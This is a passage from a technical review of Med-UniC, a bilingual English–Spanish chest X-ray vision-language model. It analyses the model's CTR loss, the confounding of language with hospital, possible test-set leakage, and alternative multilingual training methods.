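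The omission is probably a misprint. Wan and colleagues write that training drives these correlations "towards zero", which a plain sum would not do, and they take their value of $\lambda$ from *Barlow Twins*. The indices in the printed sums are also wrong, because they exclude cases where a report's number happens to equal a dimension's number.

If the training code left the square out too, a useless encoder that recorded only the language would get a perfect score on the text-feature loss. Suppose 512 of its dimensions were positive for English and negative for Spanish, and the other 512 were the reverse. The copies would agree perfectly, and the correlations between different dimensions would add up to −1,024. The unsquared loss would then be −0.0051, the lowest value it can take when the copies are identical. With the square, the same encoder has a loss of about 5.2.

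### A language dimension costs nothing

The agreement term, which Wan and colleagues call "cross-lingual invariance", measures invariance to dropout rather than to language, because both copies come from the same report in the same language.

One of the 1,024 dimensions could record only whether a report is in English or Spanish. Dropout doesn't change the language, so this dimension could match perfectly across the two copies, making its agreement penalty zero. If the other dimensions are uncorrelated with it, its decorrelation penalty is also zero. The text-feature loss therefore doesn't penalize the encoder for keeping it. If the second copy were a translation, the dimension would switch sign every time, giving a correlation of −1 and an agreement penalty of 4, the highest possible. Med-UniC doesn't use translations, although some other methods do.

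In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) split the properties of an image into content, which stays the same in every altered copy, and style, which may change. They proved that, under certain conditions, training on such copies recovers the content and discards the style. The proof does not directly apply to dropout, which alters the network and not the text, but the language of a report would count as content by this definition.

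The text-feature loss can still shrink the clusters, because its decorrelation term penalizes recording the language in many dimensions at once, and the distance between two embeddings depends on all the dimensions. The table shows typical (root mean square) distances when each dimension has a variance of 1 and 58% of the reports are in English, as in Wan and colleagues' data. Some dimensions are assumed to record only the language, and the rest to vary independently of it and of one another.

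| Dimensions recording only the language | Decorrelation penalty | Distance between reports in the same language | Distance between reports in different languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| 512 | 1.3 | 32.0 | 55.9 |

Reducing the language dimensions from 512 to one removes nearly all of the clustering, but in every row of the table, a classifier could still identify the language without error. The pressure to remove language dimensions also weakens when few remain, since ten of them add almost nothing to the loss.

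Perfect decorrelation limits the language offset even when the encoder spreads the language over many dimensions in some more complicated way. If every dimension has a variance of 1 and none correlates with another, the embeddings vary equally in all directions, with a variance of 1 in each. An offset of length $d$ contributes a variance of $p_{en}p_{es}d^2$ along its own direction, where $p_{en}$ and $p_{es}$ are the shares of English and Spanish reports. This cannot exceed 1, so

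$$d\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{en}p_{es}}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.58\times0.42}}\approx2.03,$$

compared with a typical distance of about 45 between two reports. Full decorrelation is out of reach in a batch of 128, because 128 points can vary in at most 127 directions. The best possible result for a batch of that size would still keep the offset below about 5.8.

### Mixing without matching

Removing the offset mixes the two languages, but it doesn't guarantee that reports with the same meaning end up together. Suppose training has reduced the offset to zero, and we then reverse the sign of every number in the Spanish embeddings. In the toy example, Spanish "effusion" would move from (0, 1) to (0, −1), where English "no effusion" lies.

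The change leaves both CTR losses the same, although every Spanish finding now has the opposite meaning. When the loss multiplies two numbers from Spanish reports, their reversed signs cancel, so the product stays the same. The correlation $R_{ik}$ between an English and a Spanish report changes sign, but its square does not change.

Combinations of dimensions can also reveal the language. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* points out that the Barlow Twins loss removes correlations only between pairs of dimensions. If two dimensions always have the same sign in English reports and opposite signs in Spanish ones, their signs together always identify the language. But if each dimension is positive half the time in both languages, neither reveals the language on its own, and the correlation between them is zero in a batch with equal numbers of English and Spanish reports.

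Any matching by meaning must come mostly from the X-rays. If the image encoder places effusions from Boston and Alicante close together, the image-text loss pulls "pleural effusion" and "derram pleural" together too. The reversed encoder would then have a high image-text loss. If the image encoder has instead sorted the images by hospital, the loss can match each hospital's images to its own reports without bringing the languages together. Shared words such as "pleural" may also help a little.

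Another reason CTR's effect on diagnosis is indirect is that it works on the output of its own projection network, while Med-UniC compares images with text using a different one. CTR's projection could discard the language information by itself, leaving the text embeddings used for diagnosis as clustered by language as before. Training also adjusts the last three encoder layers, which feed both projections, so CTR can affect those embeddings, but its formulas do not guarantee that it will.

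### Does CTR avoid negative pairs?

Wan and colleagues call CTR "negative-free" because they designed it to avoid negative pairs, the mismatched pairs in a contrastive loss. They avoided these pairs because medical reports resemble one another. Two patients with healthy lungs, for instance, may have almost identical reports. Boecking and colleagues had raised a similar concern about matching images to reports, since normal findings are much more common than abnormal ones.

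The concern is reasonable, but Boecking and colleagues did use negative pairs of text. They trained CXR-BERT partly by matching each report's summary to its detailed findings, with the other reports in the batch as negatives. Wan and colleagues support their argument with a chart showing high similarity between reports in both languages, measured after the hidden-word training. The chart is weak evidence that the reports have similar content because, as Gao and colleagues explain, language models trained this way tend to produce embeddings that lie in a narrow cone, where even unrelated texts can look alike.

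CTR does not fully avoid negative pairs either. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (Garrido, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines a method as sample-contrastive if it minimises the squared similarities between different samples. The text-to-text loss does this for every pair of different reports in the batch. The term "negative-free" fits the text-feature loss better, because that loss never compares two reports directly.

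Even there, the distinction is less sharp than it sounds. A batch of embeddings can be written as a grid, with a row for each report and a column for each dimension. Taking the dot product of every row with every row, including itself, and adding up the squares gives the same total as doing this with the columns. Garrido and colleagues used this fact to show that, if all rows and all columns have length 1, the objectives of pushing samples apart and decorrelating dimensions differ only by a constant. Real methods usually fix only one set of lengths, so the two objectives are closely related but not interchangeable.

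Wan and colleagues have a point that the text-to-text loss pushes similar reports apart more weakly than a contrastive loss would. Suppose that 32 of the 128 reports in a batch describe healthy lungs in nearly the same words, with correlations of 0.9. A contrastive loss between reports at a temperature of 0.07 would give each of the 32 a probability of about 1/32 of being the match. The strength of its push on each wrong pair, meaning how fast the loss falls as the pair's similarity drops, would be (1/32)/0.07 ≈ 0.45. For the text-to-text loss, the strength is 2 × 0.0051 × 0.9 ≈ 0.009, about 50 times less.

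Squaring the correlation also means that the text-to-text loss stops pushing once the correlation reaches zero. If two reports in the same language have a correlation of 0.4 and two in different languages have −0.4, the loss moves both correlations towards zero, which works against clustering by language. But if an English report and a Spanish report of the same finding have a correlation of 0.9, as they should in an encoder that ignores language, the loss pushes them apart.

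## What the Med-UniC experiments found

Wan and colleagues report that reports and X-rays form separate clusters by language, that CTR brings these clusters closer, and that the resulting model diagnoses disease better than earlier models in both languages. All these results depend on the same two collections, English reports from Boston and Spanish reports from Alicante, so whenever the language differs, the hospital does too.

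### Two very different collections

The two hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients and the form of their reports. Before releasing PadChest, Bustos and colleagues reduced words to their stems and removed common function words except *sin* ("without"), *con* ("with"), *no* and *ni* ("nor"). The median sentence has five words. One sentence from Alicante reads "Pinzamient sen costofren izquierd", meaning that the angle between the left ribs and the diaphragm is blunted. A sentence from Boston reads "Mild cardiomegaly which is stable."

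An encoder could separate these reports without learning any Spanish, for example by checking for words such as "which" and "is". If someone had stemmed half of the Boston reports and left the rest unstemmed, the two halves might have formed separate clusters too.

The X-rays may also differ in a way that Wan and colleagues did not intend. They say they excluded side views of the chest. The filter seems to have worked on the Boston data, since MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 images in total, according to Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *RadZero*. But PadChest has only 160,868 images, about 51,000 of them side views, so removing those should have left roughly 110,000. Wan and colleagues report 160,000 pairs, which matches the whole collection. That figure may be a mistake in the paper. If the side views stayed in, nearly a third of the Spanish images showed the chest from the side while the English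 ones showed it from the front or back, a difference that any image encoder would detect.

### What the plots compare

Wan and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the embeddings of 1,000 English and 1,000 Spanish image-report pairs, picked at random. t-SNE is a method for drawing points with hundreds of dimensions in two or three, designed to keep neighbours together. The text embeddings of the two languages lay closer together in the finished Med-UniC than after the hidden-word training, though Wan and colleagues still describe two clusters. The image embeddings also formed separate clusters when the model trained without CTR, but were harder to tell apart when it trained with CTR.

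The result for images is more surprising than the result for text, because X-rays contain no words. Wan and colleagues conclude that community bias affects both. But image encoders can often recognise a hospital from its X-rays, so the same plot could appear whether the encoder learned the grouping from the reports or separated the hospitals using the images alone.

CTR acts only on the text encoder, so its effect on the image embeddings is better evidence of a link to the text. But it acts on every difference between the two sets of reports, including their style and the diseases they mention, so the change in the embeddings does not show that language is the cause.

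Another weakness of the text plots is that they compare the encoder before it trained with images to the finished model, so the image-text loss may have caused some of the change. Wan and colleagues also chose the reports at random, so the Spanish reports in the plots have no English counterparts with the same meaning. If more of the Alicante reports mentioned curved spines and more of the Boston ones mentioned breathing tubes, even a perfect encoder would partly separate the two languages.

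It is also hard to judge how much closer the clusters moved, because Wan and colleagues report no measure of separation, such as the silhouette score, and t-SNE does not reliably preserve the distance between clusters.

### Prompts in English and Spanish

Wan and colleagues tested zero-shot diagnosis on two sets of clinician-labelled X-rays, CXP500, with 500 images from Stanford, and 1,000 images from PadChest. The table gives the average AUC, in percent, over all the diseases in each set.

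| Model | CXP500, English | CXP500, Spanish | PadChest, English | PadChest, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConVIRT | 59.5 | 60.5 | 45.1 | 49.1 |
| GLoRIA | 43.2 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 |
| GLoRIA, retrained on Boston data | 46.2 | 51.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |
| MGCA | 72.1 | 50.4 | 46.4 | 49.8 |
| MedKLIP | 70.5 | 55.6 | 50.5 | 51.7 |
| MRM | 65.2 | 48.3 | 50.1 | 51.4 |
| Med-UniC | 75.4 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 71.4 |

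MGCA, MedKLIP and MRM did fairly well on CXP500 with English prompts but lost 15 to 22 points with Spanish ones. The images stayed the same, so the change in language must have caused the drop, and people who prompt these models in Spanish can expect worse results.

All six rival models were trained only on English reports, so mixing languages in training did not cause the problem. Wan and colleagues suggest that these models may have absorbed "linguistic community attributes" during training, but English reports alone contain no differences between languages to absorb. A simpler explanation is that the models' text encoders had never learned Spanish.

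Zero-shot classification needs only a list of disease names, so a hospital could also remedy this simply by translating the list into English once. A Spanish-language program that sent English prompts to MGCA would get MGCA's English score of 72.1% on CXP500, slightly more than the 71.3% that Med-UniC achieves in Spanish.

Wan and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of positive diagnoses that are correct with the share of diseased cases the model finds. Spanish prompts often did better by this measure. On CXP500, they raised F1 for five of the six comparison models and raised Med-UniC's from 30.3% to 32.2%. MGCA's F1 rose from 6.5% to 22.3%, even though its AUC fell to the level of guessing.

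This is probably an effect of the cut-off. With English prompts, MGCA must have placed most diseased images closer to the negative prompt and so missed them. With Spanish prompts, it may have called many more images positive. If one image in eight shows the disease, a model that called every image positive would get an F1 of 22%. The F1 scores therefore can't show that the models diagnose better in Spanish, but they do show that changing the language can change how often a model calls an image positive.

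Med-UniC had a language gap of 4.1 points on CXP500 and 1.5 on the PadChest images. The wording of the Spanish prompts may explain some of it. Negative prompts begin with "No hay", but *hay* is on the standard list of function words that Bustos and colleagues removed, so it would rarely have appeared in the reports used for training. Wan and colleagues' printed example, "Hili Prominent", consists of clipped stems like those in the reports. A doctor would write *hilio prominente*, and ordinary Spanish like this might give different results.

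### Why did the rivals fail on the Alicante images?

On the PadChest images, every competing model scored between 45.1% and 53.1% in both languages, about as well as guessing. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that community bias harms the diagnosis of patients from non-English-speaking communities. If community bias were the reason for the low scores, other models trained only on English reports should fail on these images too.

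Models trained only on reports from Boston can still perform well on PadChest images. CheXzero, one such model, detected fluid around the lungs very accurately. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-enhanced visual-language pre-training on chest radiology images*, trained KAD on the same Boston collection. On PadChest, it reached an AUC of 91.6% for an enlarged heart and 96.6% for fluid in the lungs. Its AUC was also at least 70% on 111 of 177 findings that its classifier had not encountered in training. Park and colleagues compared KAD with their own model, RadZero, across PadChest's 192 labels. KAD averaged 75.0% and RadZero averaged 84.1%. RadZero's training reports also came only from Boston, though its image encoder had already learned from chest X-rays without reports.

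Two of the rivals did better in that comparison as well. MedKLIP scored 62.9% on PadChest, compared with 50.5% in Wan and colleagues' test, and 87.9% on the Stanford images, compared with 70.5%. GLoRIA scored 75.0% on the Stanford images, compared with 43.2%. Park and colleagues used only five findings for the Stanford images and a much larger sample of PadChest, but the different findings are unlikely to explain all of GLoRIA's 32-point difference. An AUC of 43.2% means that GLoRIA ranked healthy cases above diseased ones more often than not, and reversing its answers would have given 56.8%. The prompts or some other part of the set-up may not have suited it.

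The differences in F1 are even larger. The KAD preprint reports F1 scores of 57.0% for GLoRIA and 61.4% for MedKLIP on the Stanford images, while Wan and colleagues report 2.4% and 14.7%. The choice of cut-off could explain much of this gap. Zhang, Wu and colleagues say that KAD needs a small set of labelled images to choose its cut-offs, whereas Wan and colleagues compared the two prompts instead.

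Med-UniC's lead of about 20 points on the PadChest images is weak evidence that it overcame a language bias, because it had trained on about 160,000 images from the same hospital and the competing models had trained on none. Med-UniC also did slightly better on the PadChest images with English prompts than with Spanish ones, so familiarity with the hospital's X-rays may have mattered more than Spanish.

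### Did Med-UniC train on the test images?

The 1,000 PadChest test images come from the same collection as the Spanish training data, and Wan and colleagues do not say whether they removed these images before training. They explain on their code page that they built the test set from images with a single label. The name of the training file, "PDC_train_int", suggests that they kept some images aside, but does not prove it. The number of training pairs doesn't settle the question either, because removing 1,000 images from PadChest's 160,868 still leaves about 160,000.

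If the test images did remain in the training data, Med-UniC was trained on them alongside reports that named their findings, which could raise its score without making it better at diagnosing new patients. Removing only the test images would not fully solve the problem. Bustos and colleagues count an average of 2.37 images per patient, so another X-ray of the same person, with the same enlarged heart or pacemaker, could still be in the training set. A safe test would exclude every image of each test patient from the training data.

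This concern does not apply to CXP500, which comes from Stanford, a hospital that contributed no training data. The CXP500 scores are therefore the better guide to how Med-UniC handles Spanish prompts.

### How much CTR contributes

Wan and colleagues trained versions of Med-UniC with some parts missing to find out which parts matter. The table shows the versions' AUC scores in percent and the language gap. The first three versions all had the hidden-word training on English and Spanish reports.

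| Version | CXP500, English | CXP500, Spanish | Gap | PadChest, English | PadChest, Spanish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text loss only | 63.5 | 59.8 | 3.7 | 62.2 | 58.5 | 3.7 |
| Image-text and image losses | 68.5 | 62.1 | 6.4 | 64.6 | 61.7 | 2.9 |
| Both losses and CTR (full Med-UniC) | 75.4 | 71.3 | 4.1 | 72.9 | 71.4 | 1.5 |
| Full Med-UniC without hidden-word training | 70.3 | 65.9 | 4.4 | 65.4 | 63.7 | 1.7 |

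Wan and colleagues must have mislabeled these figures as F1. The full model's scores are identical to its AUC scores in their main results, where its F1 ranges from 30.3% to 42.6%.

Adding CTR raised the CXP500 score by 6.9 points in English and 9.2 in Spanish, narrowing the gap between the languages by 2.3 points. On the PadChest images, it raised the score by 8.3 points in English and 9.7 in Spanish, narrowing the gap by 1.4. Most of the gain was shared by both languages, since English improved three quarters as much as Spanish on CXP500.

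This helps users in both languages, but it complicates the claim that CTR works by removing a language bias. If the bias mainly hurt Spanish prompts, removing it should mainly have helped them. Wan and colleagues could reply that clustering wastes the model's capacity and so damages both languages. Alternatively, CTR may improve text embeddings in general, as Barlow Twins improves embeddings of photographs, where no language is involved.

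The gap between languages is also a poor measure of progress here. On CXP500, the simplest version had a smaller gap (3.7 points) than the full Med-UniC (4.1), although the full model was 11.5 points more accurate in Spanish. Adding the image loss to the simplest version improved the scores in both languages but widened the gap to 6.4 points. The score in Spanish, the weaker language, is a better measure. It rose from 59.8% in the simplest version to 62.1% with the image loss and 71.3% in the full model.

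English prompts did better than Spanish prompts on the Alicante X-rays in every version, including the two without CTR. This also counts against the idea that clustering seriously disrupts diagnosis. If the image encoder had placed those X-rays so close to Spanish text that English prompts no longer worked on them, Spanish prompts should have done better. The result fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a shift that affects the positive and negative prompts equally cancels out.

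Wan and colleagues give no error estimates for the zero-shot tests. For a disease present in 50 of 500 images, an AUC near 75% has a standard error of about 4 points from the random selection of patients. Averaging over several diseases reduces this error, as does using the same images for both languages. The gains of seven to ten points in all four columns are probably real, but it is much less clear whether CTR narrowed the gap by one or two points.

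### Training on English alone

Wan and colleagues also trained Med-UniC on the Boston data alone, still using CTR. They tested it on three image-only tasks: recognising COVID-19, outlining areas of pneumonia and finding foreign objects. They kept the image encoder fixed and trained a small additional network for each task on 1%, 10% or all of the labelled examples.

With CTR, adding the Alicante data improved all nine results by between 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points. But the Alicante data also increased the number of training pairs by almost three quarters and brought in a second hospital, so an extra 160,000 X-rays with English reports might have helped as much or more.

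The English-only version of Med-UniC beat the four rival models that Wan and colleagues compared it with in eight of the nine tests. (They report that it won all nine, but their comparison lists ConVIRT's COVID-19 score as 89.0%. Their main results list that score as 92.0%, which is higher than the English-only version's 91.3%.) Much of Med-UniC's advantage on image tasks therefore does not depend on Spanish.

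The COVID-19 results come closest to testing whether clustering harms the image encoder, because Wan and colleagues also report them for a bilingual version without CTR.

| Version | 1% of labels | 10% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only, with CTR | 74.7 | 85.5 | 91.3 |
| English and Spanish, without CTR | 74.5 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| English and Spanish, with CTR | 76.5 | 89.0 | 92.8 |

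The bilingual version without CTR, whose image embeddings clustered by language, was about as accurate as the English-only version. With 400 test images, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

The table omits an English-only version without CTR, and the interpretation of these figures depends on how that version would score. If it scored about the same as the English-only version with CTR, the 160,000 Alicante images would have brought almost no benefit until CTR reduced the clustering, which would support Wan and colleagues' explanation. If it scored two or three points lower, CTR would help just as much with only one language, and reducing language bias could not be the reason.

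Removing either half of CTR made the bilingual model worse on the image tasks. COVID-19 accuracy with 10% of the labels fell from 89.0% to 86.2% without the text-feature loss, and to 87.4% without the text-to-text loss. Wan and colleagues see the larger drop as evidence that learning "cross-lingual invariance" is important. Since these tasks use no text, the drop shows that the text-feature loss helps the image encoder, but not that it does so by making the representations of the two languages more alike.

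Zero-shot results for the English-only version would also be useful, but Wan and colleagues do not report any. Results with English prompts on CXP500 would show whether adding Spanish reports made the model less accurate for English users. Comparing the two versions with Spanish prompts would show how much Med-UniC gained from learning Spanish, and would be fairer than the comparison with competing models, which differ from Med-UniC in many other ways.

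None of these tests measures fairness between groups of patients. A typical measure would compare how often the model misses a disease in each group. PadChest doesn't record what language patients speak, but it records their sex and year of birth, so Wan and colleagues could have checked whether CTR helped one sex or age group more than another. The averages they report could rise even if the results for older patients got worse.

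### How a review restated the finding

Later accounts can overstate the evidence. In their 2026 review of bias in medical vision-language models, Mehda and colleagues summarise Med-UniC's main finding as "Spanish reports segregated from English despite clinical equivalence". They also write that Spanish reports can end up far from "clinically identical English ones".

Wan and colleagues plotted random reports from two hospitals and did not try to pair reports that described the same condition. A Spanish report of a broken rib should lie some distance from an English report of healthy lungs, as it would if both were in the same language. The review describes the result as a difference between translations, which is what language clustering means, but the plots only measured a difference between two collections of reports.

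Mehda and colleagues also cite Med-UniC for the claim that contrastive training pushes similar cases apart and that this pattern "recurs across languages". Wan and colleagues raised this as a concern, but they never trained a version with a contrastive loss between reports, so they did not measure the harm it would do.

A researcher could test clinical equivalence more closely with the existing model. PadChest's labels use international medical codes, so the researcher could select reports from both hospitals that mention the same findings and no others. If the nearest neighbour of a Spanish report of an enlarged heart was usually a Spanish report of something else, that would be much better evidence that the model groups reports by language at the expense of meaning. The Spanish reports would still be stemmed fragments and the English ones full sentences, unless the researcher also stemmed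 the English reports.

### Separating language from hospital

To isolate the effect of language, researchers need reports in two languages from the same hospital. They could randomly choose half of the patients in the Boston collection and have translators put their reports into ordinary Spanish. The scanners, patients and diseases in the two halves would then differ only by chance. Random selection matters because in a hospital that already works in two languages, the language of a report may depend on the doctor or the patient.

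A model trained on this mixture could still group the reports by language. But a new X-ray would contain no information about the language of its report, so the image embeddings should not separate by language. If they don't, the image clusters in Med-UniC must have depended on differences between the hospitals.

Researchers could then compare the bilingual model's accuracy with that of a model trained on the same images with all the reports in English. Because the amount and source of the data would be the same, any drop in accuracy with English prompts would come from mixing languages. They could also train both models again with CTR. If CTR helped the bilingual model much more, it would probably be correcting a language problem, whereas equal gains would suggest that it improves the embeddings in general.

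The reverse experiment would be to translate the Alicante reports into English, which would remove the language difference while keeping both hospitals. Translators would need the original sentences, because the stemmed public version leaves out word endings and small words that can matter. If the X-rays from Boston and Alicante still formed two clusters, Spanish could not be the cause of the separation.

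## Other ways to train on reports in several languages

Med-UniC trains on English and Spanish reports together and uses an extra loss, CTR, to bring the two languages' representations closer together. Other developers train on one language, translate the reports, convert them into labels, or align a multilingual text encoder with an English one. Translating the Spanish reports removes the language difference but not the differences between hospitals. A multilingual text encoder can learn Spanish without extra X-rays.

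### Keeping to one language

A hospital with enough reports doesn't have to mix languages. Englebert, Collin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Vision-Langage Alignment of Deep Learning Representations for Bone X-Rays Analysis*, used 219,675 examinations from one university hospital, each with a French report and one or more bone X-rays. Because all the examinations share one language and one hospital, the model can't use either to match images to reports.

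A good text encoder is hard to find. DrBERT, a French medical encoder, was trained on about a billion words, compared with 18 billion for the English encoder BioBERT. Multilingual encoders are trained on more text, but most of it is not medical. Englebert and colleagues therefore also tried encoders with extra training on the Unified Medical Language System, a compendium that lists different names for the same medical concept. This training makes the encoder's representations of those names more similar.

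Since the compendium includes names in several languages, this could also connect "effusion" to *derrame* without any translated reports. But it teaches only disease names, so an encoder could learn *derrame* and still misinterpret the words around it, such as *no hay* ("there is no").

### Translating the reports

A developer can translate reports into English and use them with an English text encoder. In *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding*, Wald, Hamamci and colleagues (2025) trained their COLIPRI models on chest CT scans from Turkey with reports translated into English. Their text encoder, CXR-BERT, splits many Spanish words into fragments but needed no new vocabulary for the translated text. *A Generalist Foundation Model for Total-body PET/CT Enables Diagnostic Reporting* (2026) also describes a system that uses a model to translate reports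 into English.

Wald and colleagues then used a language model to shorten the sentences and mark each finding as present or absent, which let them train directly on pairs of opposite prompts. If a report mentions a lung nodule, the model has to score the scan closer to the sentence about the nodule than to the same sentence with "No" in front. For a part of the body that the report describes as normal, they take an abnormal finding from another patient, and the model has to score the scan closer to the negated version.

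The same idea could help a bilingual model, because ordinary contrastive training on whole reports doesn't directly teach the model to tell positive prompts from negative ones. A developer could build such pairs in English and Spanish and train the model to distinguish "effusion" from "no effusion" in both languages.

Translation does not remove other traces of where the data came from. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, trained on PadChest using GPT-4 translations and standard English phrases built from the labels. They examined embeddings of OpenI, a separate collection with English reports. A simple classifier could still recover labels based on how OpenI's files were organised, though these labels may not correspond to hospitals. Of the remedies they tried, rescaling each image's features inside the network was the most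 effective, but it also reduced the model's performance on its medical task the most.

The study provides little evidence of how well translated reports train a model, because its models barely learned to match images to text. Even on PadChest, they placed the exact report among the top ten of 15,000 for at most 0.26% of images, compared with 0.07% for guessing. Many reports in the pool may have had the same text, which would make this test too strict, but Bouaziz and colleagues give no comparison with the original Spanish reports.

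### Reducing reports to findings

Two hospitals can write reports very differently in the same language. *MedTri* (Chu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removes much of this variation by rewriting each report as a list of body parts, each with a description and any diagnosis. For example, one line reads "Main pulmonary artery: Dilated; measures 39 mm", followed by a possible cause.

ChatGPT-5.1 first rewrote about 100,000 reports, and a much smaller model was then trained to imitate it so that hospitals could process reports on their own computers. Twenty physicians rated the small model's anatomical correctness at 4.84 out of 5, almost the same as ChatGPT's 4.89.

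Chu and colleagues tested whether the rewriting helps by training otherwise identical image-text models on the original and rewritten reports. They compared accuracy on X-rays and CT scans with two image encoders and different amounts of labelled data. The rewritten reports gave higher accuracy in 23 of 24 comparisons, by up to 3.0 percentage points. Reports processed with RadGraph, an older system that keeps mainly the diagnostic terms, gave lower accuracy than the originals in all 24, which suggests that removing style helps only if the description of the image is kept.

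Chu and colleagues did not compare languages, and they trained their X-ray models only on data from Boston. For a mixture like Med-UniC's, the rewriting model would have to read Spanish and write English. Even then, the lists could reveal which hospital a report came from if radiologists in Boston and Alicante mentioned different things. For example, a radiologist who lists every normal organ produces a much longer list than one who writes only about a broken rib.

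### Extracting labels from each language

A developer can also extract a list of diseases from each report and train the image model on these labels, such as "pleural effusion: present", instead of the text. *MOSAIC* describes language models that extract such labels from English, Spanish, French and Danish reports.

Its most useful test for language uses PadChest-GR, a set of findings from Alicante in Spanish and English. The patients and findings are the same in both versions, so site confounding can't explain a difference in scores. The table shows the F1, in percent, for findings that the reports mention as present, as the researchers add training data.

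| Training reports | MedGemma-4B: English / Spanish | Llama-8B: English / Spanish | Gemma-12B: English / Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 74 / 71 | 78 / 71 | 80 / 76 |
| Boston and Alicante, in English | 92 / 84 | 95 / 85 | 95 / 91 |
| Adding the Alicante reports in Spanish | 93 / 92 | 94 / 94 | 95 / 94 |
| Adding French reports | 92 / 89 | 95 / 94 | 94 / 94 |
| Adding Danish reports | 93 / 91 | 93 / 92 | 95 / 94 |

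Training on the English version alone raised the Spanish scores by 13 to 15 points, so the models mostly needed to learn the task, not the language. Adding the Spanish version then reduced the gap between the two languages from 4–10 points to at most 1, and English scores changed by no more than a point.

Scores on the Boston reports show how easily one could wrongly blame a drop on language. MedGemma-4B's score fell from 87% to 76% as the researchers added all the other collections to the training data. But most of the drop, to 78%, came when they added the English reports from Alicante, before the model had trained on any other language. Llama-8B did lose 7 points when they added Spanish reports, but Gemma-12B lost only 1, and the test had just 100 reports.

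Larger models also had less trouble with Spanish. Without examples or extra training, Llama-3B scored 60% in English and 39% in Spanish, while the 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and MedGemma scored 81% in both languages. However, these results are for reading reports, and the researchers did not train an image model on the labels.

They also tested translation, using 1,600 Danish reports and English versions produced by Gemma-27B. The scores below are F1 weighted by how often each label occurs.

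| Training text | 5% of the reports | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| English translation | 73 | 74 | 85 |
| Both | 79 | 80 | 86 |

With little data, training on the translation alone was worse than training on the original, but with all 1,600 reports the choice made no difference. Using both versions was best or tied for best throughout. A developer who has translated a set of reports may therefore get better results by training on the originals too.

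A collection can also cause problems if its labels leave information out. On the Danish reports, a model trained only on Boston data scored 34% for recognising that a report ruled out a disease. A model that had also trained on the Alicante and French data scored 13%. Those two collections label only the findings that are present, so the model had probably learned to ignore negative statements. This may do little harm if a developer counts every unmentioned finding as absent, but it matters when the difference between "ruled out" and "not mentioned" affects training.

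Training on labels keeps Spanish words out of the image model, but errors in extracting labels from Spanish reports can still affect it. Suppose the extractor catches 95% of effusions in English reports and 80% in Spanish ones, with no false alarms. For X-rays on which a patient has a 55% chance of an effusion, an image model that recognises the hospital would learn to predict about 52% for Boston and 44% for Alicante. A clinic that followed up everyone above 50% would then follow up only the Boston patient. Labels also restrict training to a fixed list of diseases, whereas a model trained on whole reports can respond to prompts about others.

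### Training one model on both languages

Some generative models learn to write reports in more than one language. *Ultrasound Report Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models for Standardized Texts* (2025) compared models trained on English translations of Chinese ultrasound reports with models trained on both languages. Adding Chinese slightly improved the English reports. CIDEr, which measures how closely generated text matches a reference, rose from 3.720 to 3.768 for one model and from 3.677 to 3.744 for another. F1 for clinical keywords also rose, by 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points.

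The gains are tiny, but they suggest that a second language doesn't necessarily interfere with the first. Translation quality also mattered. When the researchers trained on rough direct translations, the Chinese output improved but the English output became inconsistent.

Comparisons between different bilingual and English-only models are harder to interpret. *Interpretable Bilingual Multimodal Large Language Model for Diverse Biomedical Tasks* (2024) tested a bilingual English-Chinese model on reports from a Chinese hospital. Most of the models it was compared with could write only English, so the researchers used another language model to translate their output. These models could score lower because of the translation or because their reports did not follow the hospital's style, even if they had found the right disease. The researchers also used GPT-4o to translate an American test set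 into Chinese and a Chinese one into English, which better separates the effect of language from that of the hospital.

An earlier study, *A medical multimodal large language model for future pandemics* (2023), tested a model in English, Chinese and Spanish. The model writes reports, diagnoses COVID-19 and predicts how patients will fare, all accurately and with little labelled data. But good scores in three languages do not show that learning them together helped, because that requires a comparison with the same model trained on one language, as the ultrasound researchers made.

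### Copying an English text encoder

If a model already matches English text to images, a developer can keep its image encoder fixed and train only the text encoder on a new language. The image encoder then can't learn to group images by the language of their reports, but it also learns nothing from X-rays taken in Alicante.

Multilingual CLIP (MCLIP) uses the English text encoder of CLIP, a widely used model for everyday images, as the teacher for a multilingual student encoder. The student receives machine translations of English captions and learns to reproduce the teacher's embeddings of the originals by minimizing the mean squared difference between the two embeddings.

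Unlike CTR, this loss penalises a language offset directly. In the earlier toy example, English "effusion" was at (2, 1) and its Spanish translation at (−2, 1). The squared differences are 16 and 0, so the loss, which is their mean, is 8. It reaches zero only when the Spanish embedding moves to (2, 1).

You, Kang and Jung (2026), in *Topological Alignment of Shared Vision-Language Embedding Space*, argue that matching captions one at a time neglects the overall arrangement of the embeddings. Their version, ToMCLIP, adds two losses. One compares the distances between all pairs of captions in the teacher's space with those in the student's. The other compares how the captions group together, which can be pictured as drawing a circle around every embedding, enlarging all the circles at the same rate and recording the radii at which separate groups join. The student's radii should be similar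 to the teacher's.

Neither addition alone would remove a language offset, because shifting all the Spanish embeddings by the same amount, or rotating them all together, leaves the distances between them unchanged. You et al. point this out and keep MCLIP's original loss to hold the embeddings in place.

They tested the encoders using category names in 13 languages on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of everyday objects in 100 categories. The table shows the percentage of photographs for which the correct name was among the model's top ten.

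| Model | Translated captions | English | Spanish | Korean | Average of 13 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 91.1 | 63.7 | 12.4 | 39.0 |
| MCLIP | 2 million | 92.0 | 87.1 | 87.2 | 84.9 |
| ToMCLIP | 2 million | 91.4 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 85.8 |
| MCLIP | 1% of these | 79.7 | 62.2 | 65.4 | 67.9 |
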